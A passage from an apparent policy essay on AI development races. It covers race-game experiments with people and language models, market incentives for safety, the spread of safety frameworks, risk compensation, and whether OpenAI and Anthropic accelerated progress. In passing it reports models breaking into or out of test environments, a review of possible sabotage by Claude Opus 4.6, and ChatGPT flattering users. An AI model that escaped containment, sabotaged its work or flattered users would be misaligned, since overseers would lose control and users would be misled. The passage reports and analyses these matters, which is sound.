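From the second round on, participants chose the unsafe option 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Before the experiment, the researchers had predicted that participants would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but they did not. Participants' attitudes to risk, measured by a choice between gambles, did not predict how safely they played. An evolutionary model in which players strongly tend to copy success predicts almost no unsafe choices at 90%. The researchers could match the data only by assuming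 that players copy success very weakly and often try something at random.

The opponent's previous choice mattered more. The odds that a participant would choose the unsafe option were about 2.4 times as high after the opponent made an unsafe choice as after a safe one. Some of this effect may arise because some pairs were more reckless throughout, rather than because participants reacted to their opponents. In an analysis that allows for such differences, the effect is less than half as large and falls just short of statistical significance.

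The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. After a round in which both players had been safe, each step a player was behind was associated with about one-third higher odds of an unsafe choice. After a player's own unsafe choice, however, players who were further ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose unsafely again. Averaged over all situations, position had little effect. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their planned tests had failed, and they warn against reading them as cause and effect.

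Taken at face value, the estimates imply different things for a careful developer that leads and one that trails. If the careful developer pulls ahead while staying safe, its rivals see a safe choice to match, but they are also behind and tempted to catch up. For a player who had also just chosen safety, being about two steps behind would cancel the benefit of seeing the opponent do so.

A careful developer is more likely to fall behind an unsafe rival because safe work is slower, and the estimates give no sign that the rival relaxes once it has a lead. The careful developer also comes under pressure to become unsafe, since players with a safe record tended to switch when they were trailing. But nobody in the experiment was committed to safety, and participants might have treated an opponent who never switched differently. Pairing people with a computer that always plays safe would test this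 directly.

### Language models and larger races

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the two-company game against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22% and Claude Opus 5 33%. GPT-5.4-nano's rate of 54% was the closest to the 56% for people in the earlier experiment. The three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

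The averages hide large differences in behaviour. Claude Opus 5 was unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high, while GPT-5-nano hardly responded to the risk at all. People's behaviour varied much more than any model's. The researchers sorted the sequences of play into eleven common patterns and found human examples of all eleven, but 95% of GPT-5-nano's sequences fell into three.

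The study also extends the game to three, four and five companies. They still share a market worth 4 each round, and safety still costs each safe company 1, so a careful company does worse as the number of companies grows. The payoff rule gives the following earnings per round, before any prize:

| Companies | A lone safe company | Each of its unsafe rivals | Each company if all are safe |
|---|---|---|---|
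| 2 | 0.60 | 2.40 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 1.50 | 0.33 |
| 4 | −0.27 | 1.09 | 0.00 |
| 5 | −0.43 | 0.86 | −0.20 |

With five companies, safe companies lose money in every round, even if all five are safe. These sums are small compared with the prize of 100 points, but a real company has to pay its bills long before anyone wins. The result depends on the market staying the same size no matter how many companies serve it, and the market for AI has been growing fast.

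Pham and colleagues ran 180 of these larger races with two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16% of the time with three companies, 27% with four and 22% with five. GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe between 84% and 87% of the time. Neither model became steadily less safe as the number of companies grew. We can't isolate the effect of an extra competitor from these figures, because there were only ten races for each combination of model, risk level and group size, and the payoffs and the length of the instructions also changed.

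Falling behind had no consistent effect either. GPT-5.4-nano behaved much the same in every position. Under the standard instructions, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 20% of the time when leading or tied for the lead and 33% when it was last. When the instructions described the company's executive as a risk-taker, the order reversed, with 63% for leaders and 50% for those in last place. The researchers suspect that the order reversed because companies that had often been unsafe had moved faster and so reached the lead. The same problem complicates any estimate of the effect of position in the human data.

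The description of the executive mattered far more than position in the race. Changing the description from very cautious to very risk-loving raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Language models may also follow the race poorly. In a separate check, Pham and colleagues found that a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. The seven models in the main comparison may do better, but the researchers did not give them the same test.

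### From a £2 prize to a frontier laboratory

The language models are poor stand-ins for companies because their play depends heavily on how the researchers word the instructions. A model's play is also not evidence about the company that made it, so Claude's relative caution does not suggest that Anthropic would be cautious in a race.

People are better stand-ins for AI companies, but only for some purposes. The participants were 28 years old on average, 44% came from South Africa, and each could earn a bonus of at most £5 in a session of about 20 minutes. A setback cost them a few pounds and hurt nobody else. They could not talk to their opponent, hire a safety team or answer to a board. Companies could be more careful than the participants because they have much more to lose, or less careful because the prize is much bigger. We can't tell which from the experiment, so its 56% figure can't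 be used to estimate how often companies would cut corners.

The tendency to match an opponent is more likely to carry over to AI developers. Fernández Domingos and Han point out that strategies that copy the other player's last move are among the most common in many earlier experiments on repeated cooperation. But matching depends on seeing what the other player did. Participants learned their opponent's exact choice after every round, whereas an AI developer learns about most of a rival's precautions from the rival's own announcements and may not believe them.

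## Do rivals adopt the entrant's safety practices and research?

In the experiment, players tended to match the choice they had just seen their opponent make. Anthropic's hope for a race to the top depends on real developers matching their rivals' safety practices in a similar way. If they do, a careful developer can make the race safer without winning it.

Dario Amodei has argued that a safety-focused developer influences its rivals through its customers, the people who want to work for it, and regulation. A bank that wants a model to handle account records will prefer one that doesn't leak them, and a rival that loses the contract has a reason to fix its leaks. Few people know how to train a frontier model, so it matters to a careless employer when researchers who worry about AI turn it down. Insurers could charge a careful developer less. Regulators can require a precaution more easily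 once one company has taken it and stayed in business, because its rivals can no longer call it impossible.

Each of these groups must be able to tell a careful developer from a careless one, and must care enough to act on the difference. The rival must also find that copying the precaution is its best response. It could instead compete for the same customers in other ways, such as by cutting prices, as OpenAI did in September 2026.

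### Harms that buyers notice

The argument is much stronger for everyday faults than for catastrophes. A developer would, for example, spend $50 million to stop its model from inventing figures in financial reports if that kept customers who bring in $200 million of profit.

The other improvement costs $50 million and lowers the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by one in 20,000, which is worth $500 million to the world. But the developer can't lose more than the $500 billion it is worth, so its owners gain only $25 million from the improvement, less than it costs them. Customers have little reason to make up the difference, since a customer who pays extra for protection against a global disaster gets no more of it than everyone else. Insurers are not much help either, because none could pay a $10 trillion claim.

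Buyers also learn about the two kinds of harm at very different speeds. A bank finds out within weeks whether a model invents figures. But if one developer has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and another has a 0.5% chance, there is an 86% chance that neither will have caused one after ten years, and buyers could not tell from their records that one was twice as dangerous.

### Where the pressure falls

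Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, calculates how much firms would invest in safety if they cared only about profit. The paper assumes that one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If an agency's chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency bears the cost. The provider and the agencies can reduce such mistakes by paying for safety training data. The provider's data helps every agency, while an agency's own data helps only that agency but suits its needs better.

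The provider first chooses an amount of data, n. The agencies then negotiate their fees, choose how much data of their own to add, k, and compete for customers. An agency's cost for each unit it sells is

c = a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β

where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model and the fraction is the added cost of accidents. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the provider's data carries over to the agencies' work, and β measures how quickly accidents fall as data grows.

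Competition makes the agencies spend more on safety than would be most profitable for the industry. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from the others, and it ignores their losses when deciding how much to spend. Suppose there are five agencies, their services are moderately similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), and accident costs halve whenever safety data doubles. By Tsoy's formulas, each agency then has 53% more safety data than would maximise the industry's profit.

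However, adding competitors does not keep raising safety, because each agency sells less in a crowded market and so gains less from avoiding accidents. Under the same assumptions, going from two agencies to five reduces each one's safety data by 17%.

The provider has weaker incentives to improve safety, because it pays for none of the accidents. It gains from safety only by charging more for a safer model, and the agencies negotiate to keep part of the benefit. Suppose the two sides have equal bargaining power, the agencies pay by subscription, and the provider needs four times as much data to help them twice as much. The provider then collects a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry. The agencies make up the difference with their own data, so their chatbots are just as safe, but at a higher cost.

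OpenAI and Anthropic are like the provider in Tsoy's model when they sell their AI models to other businesses. Tsoy leaves out catastrophes, and those businesses would find it harder to fill gaps in the provider's safety work there. A travel agency can train its chatbot not to give legal advice, but it can't stop the underlying AI model from breaking out of its developer's test environment.

A second provider would not necessarily lead to more investment in safety. In an appendix, Tsoy argues that competing providers would charge lower fees but invest the same amount in safety. Fees would fall because the agencies could threaten to go elsewhere, but investment would not rise because an additional unit of safety would be worth no more to the agencies than before. The argument is only a sketch, and it does not compare a careful provider with a careless one, so it leaves open what a safety-focused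 entrant would do.

Making the provider liable for some of the accidents that the agencies now pay for does not help either, because the provider raises its fees to cover the cost and nobody's investment changes. A new penalty on top of the existing ones does increase investment, provided that training can prevent most of the accidents.

### The developers that don't follow

Steven Adler, who used to lead dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI, accepts that competition fixes some problems. In *Don't rely on a "race to the top"* (April 2025), he notes that customers get upset when a model is untrustworthy, and that developers then hurry to repair it. But even these repairs can be patchy. When he tested in May 2025 whether OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from flattering its users, he called the results "extremely weird".

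Adler mainly objects that pressure to be safer does not make every developer safe enough. Anthropic often cites its safety framework as proof that others follow, but Meta took 17 months to publish one. If any single developer can cause a disaster, the last to adopt a precaution matters as much as the first. If each of five developers independently has an 80% chance of adopting it, the chance that all five do is only 33%. Adler therefore wants governments to raise the minimum standard as well.

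The best reply is that the developers slowest to adopt a precaution may not be the dangerous ones. If only the most capable systems can cause a catastrophe, adoption by the two or three leaders matters most, and a long delay at a company further behind does less harm. A voluntary practice can also help bring about the minimum standard that Adler wants, since legislators can copy an existing document.

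Adler himself says that, as far as he knows, Anthropic has never claimed that a race to the top would be sufficient. The two sides therefore disagree less than their slogans suggest. They differ over how much safety to expect before there is a law. The reply is weaker if companies further back can catch up quickly.

### How safety frameworks spread

Frontier safety frameworks are the best available test of adoption, because companies publish them and outsiders can date them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, issued in September 2023, defined a series of AI Safety Levels modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each higher level required stronger security and stricter limits on use, and Anthropic promised to pause training if a model's abilities advanced faster than its safeguards. Anthropic (2026) describes the policy as an attempt to deal with risks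 that don't exist when a company writes the rules but could emerge quickly.

OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework, which graded models' risk from low to critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI would release a model only if it scored medium or below after safeguards, and would continue developing it only if it scored high or below. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. It set "critical capability levels" for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research, and linked them to security measures and limits on deployment.

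Later that month, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They agreed to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to say what level of risk they considered intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that four more companies joined later and that twelve companies had published frameworks.

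METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, names six signatories without a framework, including Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices.

Governments then began to require such documents. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires a written safety plan. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce their risks and report serious incidents.

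In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write safety frameworks and with the idea behind both American laws, though he is critical of the company's latest policy. If he is right, this is the largest effect any safety-focused entrant has had on its rivals.

### Did rivals copy Anthropic?

The order of events fits this account, but a government request and common advice could have led several companies to write similar documents even if Anthropic had never existed. In autumn 2023 the British government asked six leading companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, to set out their safety policies before its summit at Bletchley Park, so OpenAI was already under pressure to write something when it drew up its framework. METR was also urging every developer to adopt such a policy.

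The later frameworks look still more like a response to governments. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Cohere all published theirs in February 2025, the month of the Seoul deadline. If they had mainly been trying to keep up with Anthropic, they would have had little reason to all wait 17 months and then publish within days of one another. Anthropic may still have influenced them indirectly, because Seoul's organisers asked for a kind of document that it had already shown to be workable.

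Better evidence would come from companies that faced pressure from competitors or from governments, but not both. If copying matters, a company that competes with Anthropic for customers and staff should adopt a practice sooner than one that faces the same governments but sells to different buyers. Internal emails might show what executives were reacting to, as they did for OpenAI's founding. It would also help to find two companies using the same unusual threshold, since a regulator's general request can't explain that match.

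It would be especially informative to see whether rivals follow Anthropic in loosening safety commitments. In February 2026 Anthropic weakened its commitment not to release potentially unsafe models, so that it no longer applies when a competitor has already released one. If rivals had been following Anthropic, some of them should loosen their own frameworks too, whereas they should leave them unchanged if governments were the main cause. The test is imperfect because SB 53, which took effect a month earlier, made it harder to abandon a framework.

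On present evidence, Anthropic probably supplied the format for safety frameworks and sped up their adoption at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, while governments did most to spread them further. Stelling and colleagues gave most frameworks low scores, which suggests that the format spread more easily than the substance.

### Outside evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, responded far more quickly. On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to this whatever other companies did. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, the news agency ANI reported that month.

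Copying is the more natural explanation here, because Altman was answering a specific proposal from Anthropic. But both companies also needed to reassure the public after that summer's break-ins by their models, which gave them a common reason to act.

Anthropic had already worked with outside reviewers. In March 2026, METR published a review of the company's report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work. A METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents within the company, and found several new vulnerabilities. An evaluator with a permanent place could do this kind of work continuously.

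The White House accord, which both companies signed later that month, calls for each signatory to have an independent external auditor or evaluator, internal controls, a team to check those controls, and a board committee to oversee the results. As Gan points out, the accord sets no penalties and does not require companies to publish what the auditors find. In early October the pledges were less than a month old, so it was too early to tell whether OpenAI would keep them.

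A resident evaluator can reassure rivals, as Fudenberg and Koh suggest, only if the rivals learn what it finds. An evaluator that reports only to the company's own board may catch dangerous mistakes, but it gives rivals no reason to slow down.

### Sharing safety research

A developer can also help its rivals by giving them better safety methods. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists ways to do this, such as testing each other's models, reporting accidents and near misses, exchanging methods and pooling computing power. In a 2025 pilot, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for signs of misaligned behaviour. They and four other companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit that funds independent safety research. Its members agreed in March 2025 to share information about risks, though few details of how they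 do so are public.

Competition law may discourage closer cooperation. If rivals agree to pause development, for example, they restrict output, which antitrust authorities normally try to prevent. Felstead argues that the possibility of an antitrust case can deter companies, even if their fears turn out to be unfounded. In 2024 Anthropic asked American regulators to explain what kinds of safety coordination the law allows.

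Any rival can use published safety research without an agreement. A rival also gives up less by using it than by promising to slow down, so it should spread more easily than other forms of caution. But safer methods may lead to risk compensation, in which rivals respond by taking more risks, as a driver with better brakes may go faster.

The earlier race between developers A and B for a prize of 100 shows how this could happen if we suppose that fast work carries a 60% risk of disaster instead of 40%. If B is careful, A expects 45 from being careful too and only 32 from going fast. Both can therefore stay careful, with a 10% risk of disaster. Now someone publishes a method that cuts the risk of fast work back to 40%. Going fast is now worth 48 to A, so it speeds up, and B does the same. The risk of disaster rises from 10% to 40%, even though the method made fast work safer.

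Research that makes careless work less dangerous can lead developers to take less care. The technique that A published in the earlier example had the opposite effect because it sped up careful work, and research of that kind encourages caution.

If LawZero's Scientist AI oversaw other developers' agents well, it might catch mistakes that would otherwise cause harm. But with a good enough overseer, OpenAI might have released the model it shelved in September 2026.

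### When better safety raises the risk

In the preliminary paper *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) study this problem in a race between two states. Each state can wait, deploy a weaker version of a technology that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. The powerful version is more likely to win the race but more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. In each period, each state has some chance of learning more, and a state that fully masters the technology can use it without risk. A disaster reduces each state's utility by 1, and losing the race reduces the loser's utility by e, which measures the enmity between the states.

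In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3, the weaker version carries a 5% risk each time a state deploys it, and one state starts slightly ahead. The next table gives the chance, calculated from their assumptions, that the race eventually ends in disaster. Where the race could go more than one way, they assume it goes the safest way.

| Risk each time a state deploys the powerful version | What the states do | Chance the race ends in disaster |
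|---|---|---|
| 25% | Wait, and deploy the weaker version if they draw level | 3.7% |
| 18% | The leader deploys the weaker version, and both deploy the powerful one if they draw level | 9.4% |
| 16% | Both always deploy the most powerful version they can | 17% |
| 6% | Both always deploy the most powerful version they can | 6.4% |

When the powerful version's risk falls from 25% to 16%, the overall danger rises more than fourfold because the states stop waiting. Further reductions in its risk lower the overall danger, since the states can't become any more reckless, but even at 6% the race is more dangerous than it was at 25%.

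How much safety must improve before it reduces the total risk depends on the enmity between rivals. Bitter rivals will use the powerful version even when it is very dangerous, so making it safer can't make them much more reckless. Stafford and colleagues find that safety research is therefore more likely to reduce the total risk when enmity is high. More moderate rivals start out more cautious and have more room to become reckless, so an improvement has to be larger before it helps.

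When a safety-focused developer publishes a safety method, the effect on its competitors depends on how hard they are already racing. Publishing is unlikely to make them more dangerous if they would go as fast as possible anyway. But if fear of an accident is holding them back, the method might reduce that fear and remove the restraint that is keeping the race safe.

### How much of the gain survives

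In Gan's model, laboratories are already racing hard, and risk compensation cancels only part of the gain from safety spending. When every laboratory's safety share rose from 5% to 25%, the risk fell only to 53.6%, partly because the laboratories also sped up. They raised the share they spend on capability from 50% to 75%, which left nothing for customers. If they had kept their original pace, the risk would have fallen to about 46% by Gan's formulas.

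Shared research might instead make each unit of safety work more productive.

| Productivity of safety research | Risk if the pace stays the same | Risk once laboratories speed up | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 63.0% | 66.1% | 26% |
| 1.5 times | 51.1% | 59.1% | 34% |
| 2 times | 31.6% | 44.0% | 29% |

Laboratories speed up because, at their previous pace, each extra month of delay now removes less danger, while the reward for arriving early is unchanged. Even so, between two-thirds and three-quarters of the benefit remains. An entrant whose research doubled the productivity of everyone's safety work would lower the risk by 31 percentage points, compared with 18 points if one of the three laboratories almost stopped. These figures depend on the same illustrative assumptions as Gan's other results, including a very high initial risk.

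They also assume that a successful safety method reduces the total danger rather than just postponing it. *AI Safety* (2024), a philosophical paper, describes a rock climber who is certain to fall. Chalk improves her grip, so she climbs higher and falls further. Similarly, if AI systems are bound to fail eventually, safety measures could delay the failure until the systems are powerful enough to do much more harm. The argument is valid on its assumptions, but its conclusion depends mostly on failure being certain. If the chalk gives the climber a fair chance of reaching the top, she may be better off with it.

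A developer could try to prevent risk compensation by sharing its knowledge only with rivals that accept limits. The paper *The IAEA Solution* analyses a pact in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the follower gives up one kind of technology in return. Such a pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement, because each side loses something by breaking it. But it only works for knowledge the leader can withhold, so a laboratory that publishes all its safety research has none left to trade.

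Gan finds that sharing capability research could slow the race even more, though most safety-focused developers would expect the reverse. If every laboratory published its advances immediately, none could get ahead, so none would have a competitive reason to hurry. They would all slow to the pace a common rule would set, with a 6% risk of catastrophe. In practice, laboratories would publish late or withhold their best results, and foreign rivals could use whatever they published. If only one careful laboratory shared its advances, the race would not slow in this way, because its rivals could keep theirs secret and still try to get ahead.

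## Did OpenAI and Anthropic speed up the race?

OpenAI published some of its most important capability research before 2021, and critics of safety-focused developers entering the race trace much of today's competition to that research. They say that the papers, and later ChatGPT, showed other companies what to build and persuaded investors to fund it. Several of the researchers who did this early work cared a great deal about safety and later founded Anthropic.

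### What OpenAI published

In 2017 Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and colleagues showed how to train an AI system on people's judgements about which of two attempts was better. The method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, lets people teach goals that are hard to write down. It needed little human labour, since people judged less than 1% of what the system did. Developers later used it to turn language models into chatbots that follow instructions, which made the models much easier to sell.

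According to Karen Hao, a journalist who wrote a history of OpenAI, Amodei wanted to try the method on a language model good enough to discuss human values. His teams trained larger and larger models. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and GPT-3, in 2020, had 175 billion. In January 2020, Amodei, Jared Kaplan and colleagues published "scaling laws", which describe how a language model improves as its makers add data, computing power and parameters. A rival could use them to estimate how much better a larger model would be before paying to train it.

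Hao reports that some researchers at OpenAI wanted to scale up gradually, while Amodei argued for going as fast as possible. He wanted to use all ten thousand chips in a new Microsoft supercomputer for GPT-3, at a time when most researchers considered a few dozen a lot. He thought that if OpenAI got far enough ahead, it could take its time making the models safe before releasing them.

Armstrong and colleagues' model supports this reasoning, because in it a bigger lead lets the leader be safer. But OpenAI helped rivals follow by describing how it had built GPT-3 and by opening GPT-3 to outside software developers in June 2020, apparently sooner than Amodei wanted.

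Researchers at rival companies reacted before their managers did. Geoffrey Irving, who had joined DeepMind from OpenAI in October 2019, circulated a memo there in favour of scaling up language models, and DeepMind later moved more resources into them, after GPT-3. Jeff Dean, then head of Google Research, urged his division to pool its computing power and train one giant model, but Google's leaders did not take up the idea. Meta's leaders were not interested either. On Hao's account, the papers alone did not start an all-out race.

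### ChatGPT and the money that followed

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, changed the managers' minds. Google's leaders declared a "code red" and merged their two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, to build what became Gemini. Mark Zuckerberg committed Meta to the race. A researcher told Hao that companies and investors in China began to fund very large models only after ChatGPT had shown how they might earn the money back. Hao concludes that other companies and investors in Silicon Valley had also held back from spending without limit until then.

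In the earlier two-developer example, entry did the most harm when the incumbent would have been careful without a rival. The critics' best evidence that Google was such an incumbent is its behaviour between the releases of GPT-3 and ChatGPT, which comes close to showing what it would have done without OpenAI. For more than two years, Google had the published research, the chips and a senior manager arguing for a giant model, but it did not hurry.

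OpenAI's models also helped it raise money for their successors. In 2019 Microsoft was considering a $1 billion investment, and Bill Gates was the last person it needed to win over. He wanted an AI that could read books and help with research. OpenAI researchers flew to Seattle that April to show him an enlarged GPT-2, and he softened enough for the deal to go through. Amazon later invested $8 billion in Anthropic.

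Talent moved in the same way. Investors worried about AI safety gave DeepMind some of its early money. OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind once Google owned it, and Anthropic's founders distrusted OpenAI. The April Fools' post *It's time for safety conscious researchers to leave Anthropic* satirizes this pattern by urging worried staff to found a safer laboratory. The scaling laws also gave Anthropic's founders a reason to rush. One of those who left OpenAI with Amodei told Hao that the cost of training a frontier model was rising so fast that they were "on a clock".

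### What the founders believed about Google

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, told the jury that Musk had cared about beating Google in the AI race, not about keeping OpenAI a nonprofit (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Savitt had an obvious interest in saying so, but Musk himself traced OpenAI's origins to an argument in which Google's co-founder Larry Page called him a "specieist" (Fortune, 2026). Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reports that much of Musk's early testimony concerned the founders' search for enough money to compete with Google.

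Musk came to think that OpenAI had essentially no chance against Google DeepMind. He said so in messages to Shivon Zilis, an associate who stayed close to OpenAI, according to Robertson (2026), who covered the trial. He also wrote in an email to Gabe Newell of the games company Valve, another trial exhibit, that he had lost confidence in OpenAI competing with "Google/Deepmind" (Field, Robertson and Lawler, 2026).

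OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The first Google model to score higher in the records of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, dates from May 2024. If Musk had been right, Google would have built powerful AI first anyway, so OpenAI could hardly have brought it forward. But OpenAI's founders seem to have overestimated how close Google was, much as Joseph Rotblat later thought he had overestimated Germany's bomb project.

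The advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The verdict is not evidence on whether OpenAI's leaders sped up AI, because the case was about whether they had betrayed the company's founding mission.

### From holding Claude back to taking the lead

Anthropic at first tried not to speed up the race. It trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. In its 2023 essay on AI safety, Anthropic said it generally did not publish capability research because it did not want to speed up progress. It also said it had begun to deploy Claude now that the model was closer to what the public could already use.

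If Anthropic had released Claude in spring 2022, it might have alarmed Google half a year before ChatGPT did. Holding Claude back therefore probably delayed the race a little, but only until OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Anthropic soon became more ambitious. In a pitch to investors that TechCrunch obtained in April 2023, it proposed spending $1 billion over 18 months to build a model ten times as capable as the most powerful AI of the day. In early 2024 its Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4. That October it released an early version of Claude that could operate a web browser by itself, a kind of product that many safety researchers had hoped nobody would rush to build.

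In April 2026 Anthropic was again withholding a model, Mythos, which was unusually good at cyberattacks. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appeared to be almost as good at them, and that OpenAI released a version to the public, relying on safeguards to block dangerous uses. OpenAI must have begun training GPT-5.5 well before then, so it probably wasn't a response to Mythos. But as in 2022, Anthropic's restraint kept a dangerous ability from the public only until a rival released a similar model.

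### Who moved the frontier?

A developer can take the lead without speeding up progress much, for example if it narrowly beats the old record a few weeks before a rival would have. Epoch AI combines more than 50 tests of AI models into a single capability score, which makes it possible to distinguish taking the lead from speeding up progress. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on this scale, and GPT-5 scores 150.

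Epoch AI lists 17 models that set a new record between GPT-4's release and June 2026. The totals below are based on that list. The last column covers the 1,183 days from GPT-4's release until Claude Fable 5 took the lead on 9 June 2026.

| Developer | Records set after GPT-4 | Points added to the record | Days in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 12 | 29.3 | 1,014 |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | 4.7 | 45 |
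| Anthropic | 3 | 2.3 | 124 |

OpenAI contributed four-fifths of the rise. In late 2024, its o1-mini and o1 models added 6.6 and 6.0 points, together more than a third of the total. They were among the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

Anthropic set the record three times, by only 0.3, 1.2 and 0.8 points, all less than the uncertainty in the scores. An earlier edition of the index had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro slightly ahead of Claude Fable 5. If every Claude model were removed and nothing else changed, the record would have been lower on only 124 of the 1,183 days, and never by more than 1.2 points, or about one month of progress at the pace since 2024. But the index has no score for Mythos, so it may understate what Anthropic had achieved in private.

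The calculation also leaves out any effect on rivals. The lead passed from one developer to another nine times in this period. (Globaia, a website that charts Epoch AI's data, counts 12 changes, using a version of the scores with different values.) OpenAI took back the lead 40 days after Claude 3 Opus, 84 days after Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and within about three weeks both times that Google overtook it. Competition may have led OpenAI to release finished models sooner, but these quick releases are weak evidence that it developed them faster, because nobody can develop a frontier model from scratch in three weeks.

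Epoch AI estimates that the pace of the whole frontier rose from about 8 points a year before April 2024 to about 15 afterwards. Reasoning models seem to explain more of this rise than closer competition does, though competition might also have contributed, since the rise came soon after Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's lead of nearly a year. Epoch AI notes that the rise roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, and models without this ability improved by only 6 points a year. That comparison isn't entirely fair, because developers shifted their efforts towards reasoning models once they saw how well these worked.

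By these figures, Anthropic as a company has done little to advance the frontier directly, while OpenAI has done a great deal. But the scores begin in 2023, too late to measure the effect of GPT-3 or ChatGPT. Critics who blame Anthropic's founders for speeding up the race are mostly referring to the work they did at OpenAI.

### What would have happened without them?

Defenders of the two companies reply that others would have built similar systems soon afterwards. Google researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind GPT-3 and its successors. Chips were getting cheaper, and the internet was full of text to train on. Without OpenAI, many of its researchers would have worked elsewhere, quite possibly at Google, with far more computing power than a young nonprofit could offer.

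Rivals catch up quickly, which gives this defence some support. The next table, calculated from Epoch AI's scores, shows how long several of OpenAI's records stood before another developer beat them.

| OpenAI's model | Released | First rival model to beat it | Months until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Claude 3 Opus | 11.5 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | 4.3 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.2 |
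| o3 | April 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 7.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 |

Google released a reasoning model in December 2024, three months after OpenAI released its first. Google was probably already working on the idea, since three months is very little time to copy a reasoning model. Chinese developers are not far behind either. Epoch AI finds that their models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and never by less than four.

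We can't infer from these gaps how long OpenAI's rivals would have taken without it, because they could study its products, read its early papers and hire its staff. After ChatGPT, they also had a strong commercial reason to hurry. The first model to beat GPT-4 came from Anthropic, an offshoot of OpenAI. If we exclude Anthropic as well, the gap is the 14 months Google took to release a model that beat GPT-4, and Google was hurrying throughout that time.

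A critic would therefore treat 14 months as a minimum, because a less alarmed Google would have needed longer and might have waited for years. A defender would call it an overestimate, because Google would have moved faster if it had employed OpenAI's best researchers. OpenAI made no difference only if Google's managers would have changed their minds on their own at about the time ChatGPT changed them. For the difference to be many years, every other company and government would have had to hold off from trying a giant language model in the meantime, even though the cost of doing so was falling.

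Few people have estimated how much sooner products arrived because of OpenAI or Anthropic. At least one critic guesses that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by a few years or more, but offers no calculation. Google's long hesitation makes a shift of a year or two plausible. Anthropic's direct effect was probably much smaller, perhaps weeks or a few months, not counting the effect of any extra spending by rivals in response to its competition. By the time Anthropic released a product, ChatGPT was on the market and Google had declared its code red, so the race would have gone ahead without it. Its founders would probably have done similar work at OpenAI or another laboratory.

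Releasing a chatbot early doesn't necessarily bring later systems forward by the same amount. If ChatGPT came two years early but the next advances had to wait for new chips and power stations, much of the head start would disappear. But ChatGPT also attracted the money that is paying for them. If OpenAI has brought superintelligence closer, the investment it set off probably contributed more than any of its models.

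### Is it worse if powerful AI arrives sooner?

Some people at OpenAI thought that faster progress could make AI safer. Their argument was about hardware overhang, which is computing power that exists but that nobody has yet used to train AI. If chips keep improving while AI research stands still, the overhang grows. When somebody then builds large models, they can scale up very quickly, which leaves society little time to adjust. Early progress uses up the overhang, so later progress can go only as fast as factories make new chips.

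Sam Altman made this case in a 2023 essay on OpenAI's plans, favouring an early start followed by slow progress. Christiano, who worked on safety at OpenAI in its early years, later judged the effect had been real. He guessed that it did more good than all the extra safety research that slower AI progress over the previous five years would have allowed.

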